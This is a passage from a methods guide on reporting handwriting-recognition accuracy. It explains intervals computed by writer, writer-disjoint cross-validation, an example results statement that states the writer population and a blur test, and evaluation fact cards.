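The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 and grows as the number of writers falls, from 2.09 for 20 writers to 3.18 for four. Suppose the group with 20 writers uses five-fold cross-validation, which tests each writer once, and the writers' accuracies average 95% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The interval runs from about 92% to 98%. With four writers and the same spread, it would extend more than nine points on either side of the average and exceed 100%. The method is rough, because accuracies cluster near 100% and the five networks share much of their training data. Publishing all 20 writers' accuracies would let readers see whether one or two writers account for most of the errors.

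The group could then replace "our model is robust" with a statement like this:

Networks trained on 16 of 20 writers correctly classified 95% of the isolated characters written by the other four, averaged over five splits, with each writer in the test set once (800 images; 95% interval by writer, 92% to 98%). All the writers were students aged 18 to 25 at one college and used the same printed form and scanner. Accuracy was 88% on copies of the test images blurred by software. The tests included no older writers, other types of paper, or phone photographs.

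The statement specifies the population, the split, the number of writers and images, and the shift the group tested. It also gives the loss under blur, so readers can decide whether seven points is acceptable. A full paper should also give the program's settings, because "blurred" alone is too vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains similar template sentences with blanks for the effect and its interval, and advises against general statements that leave out the study's conditions.

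A standard form can help keep these details with the dataset. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a short card for each evaluation that lists its purpose, data source, splits and quality checks. The ImageNet example gives the number of images in each split. A card for handwriting should also list the number of writers in each split and whether any writer appears in more than one. Similarly, Ulurmak and Kurban's survey recorded each result with its dataset version and test conditions where these were available, and kept only a narrower claim where they weren't.

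Builders who didn't record the writers can't calculate an interval by writer. They can still report that they divided the images at random and that the same people probably wrote both training and test images, which limits the claim to writers whose work is in the training set. Builders of future collections can avoid the problem by giving each contributor a code, which can be anonymous, printing it on that person's sheets and copying it into the image file names.
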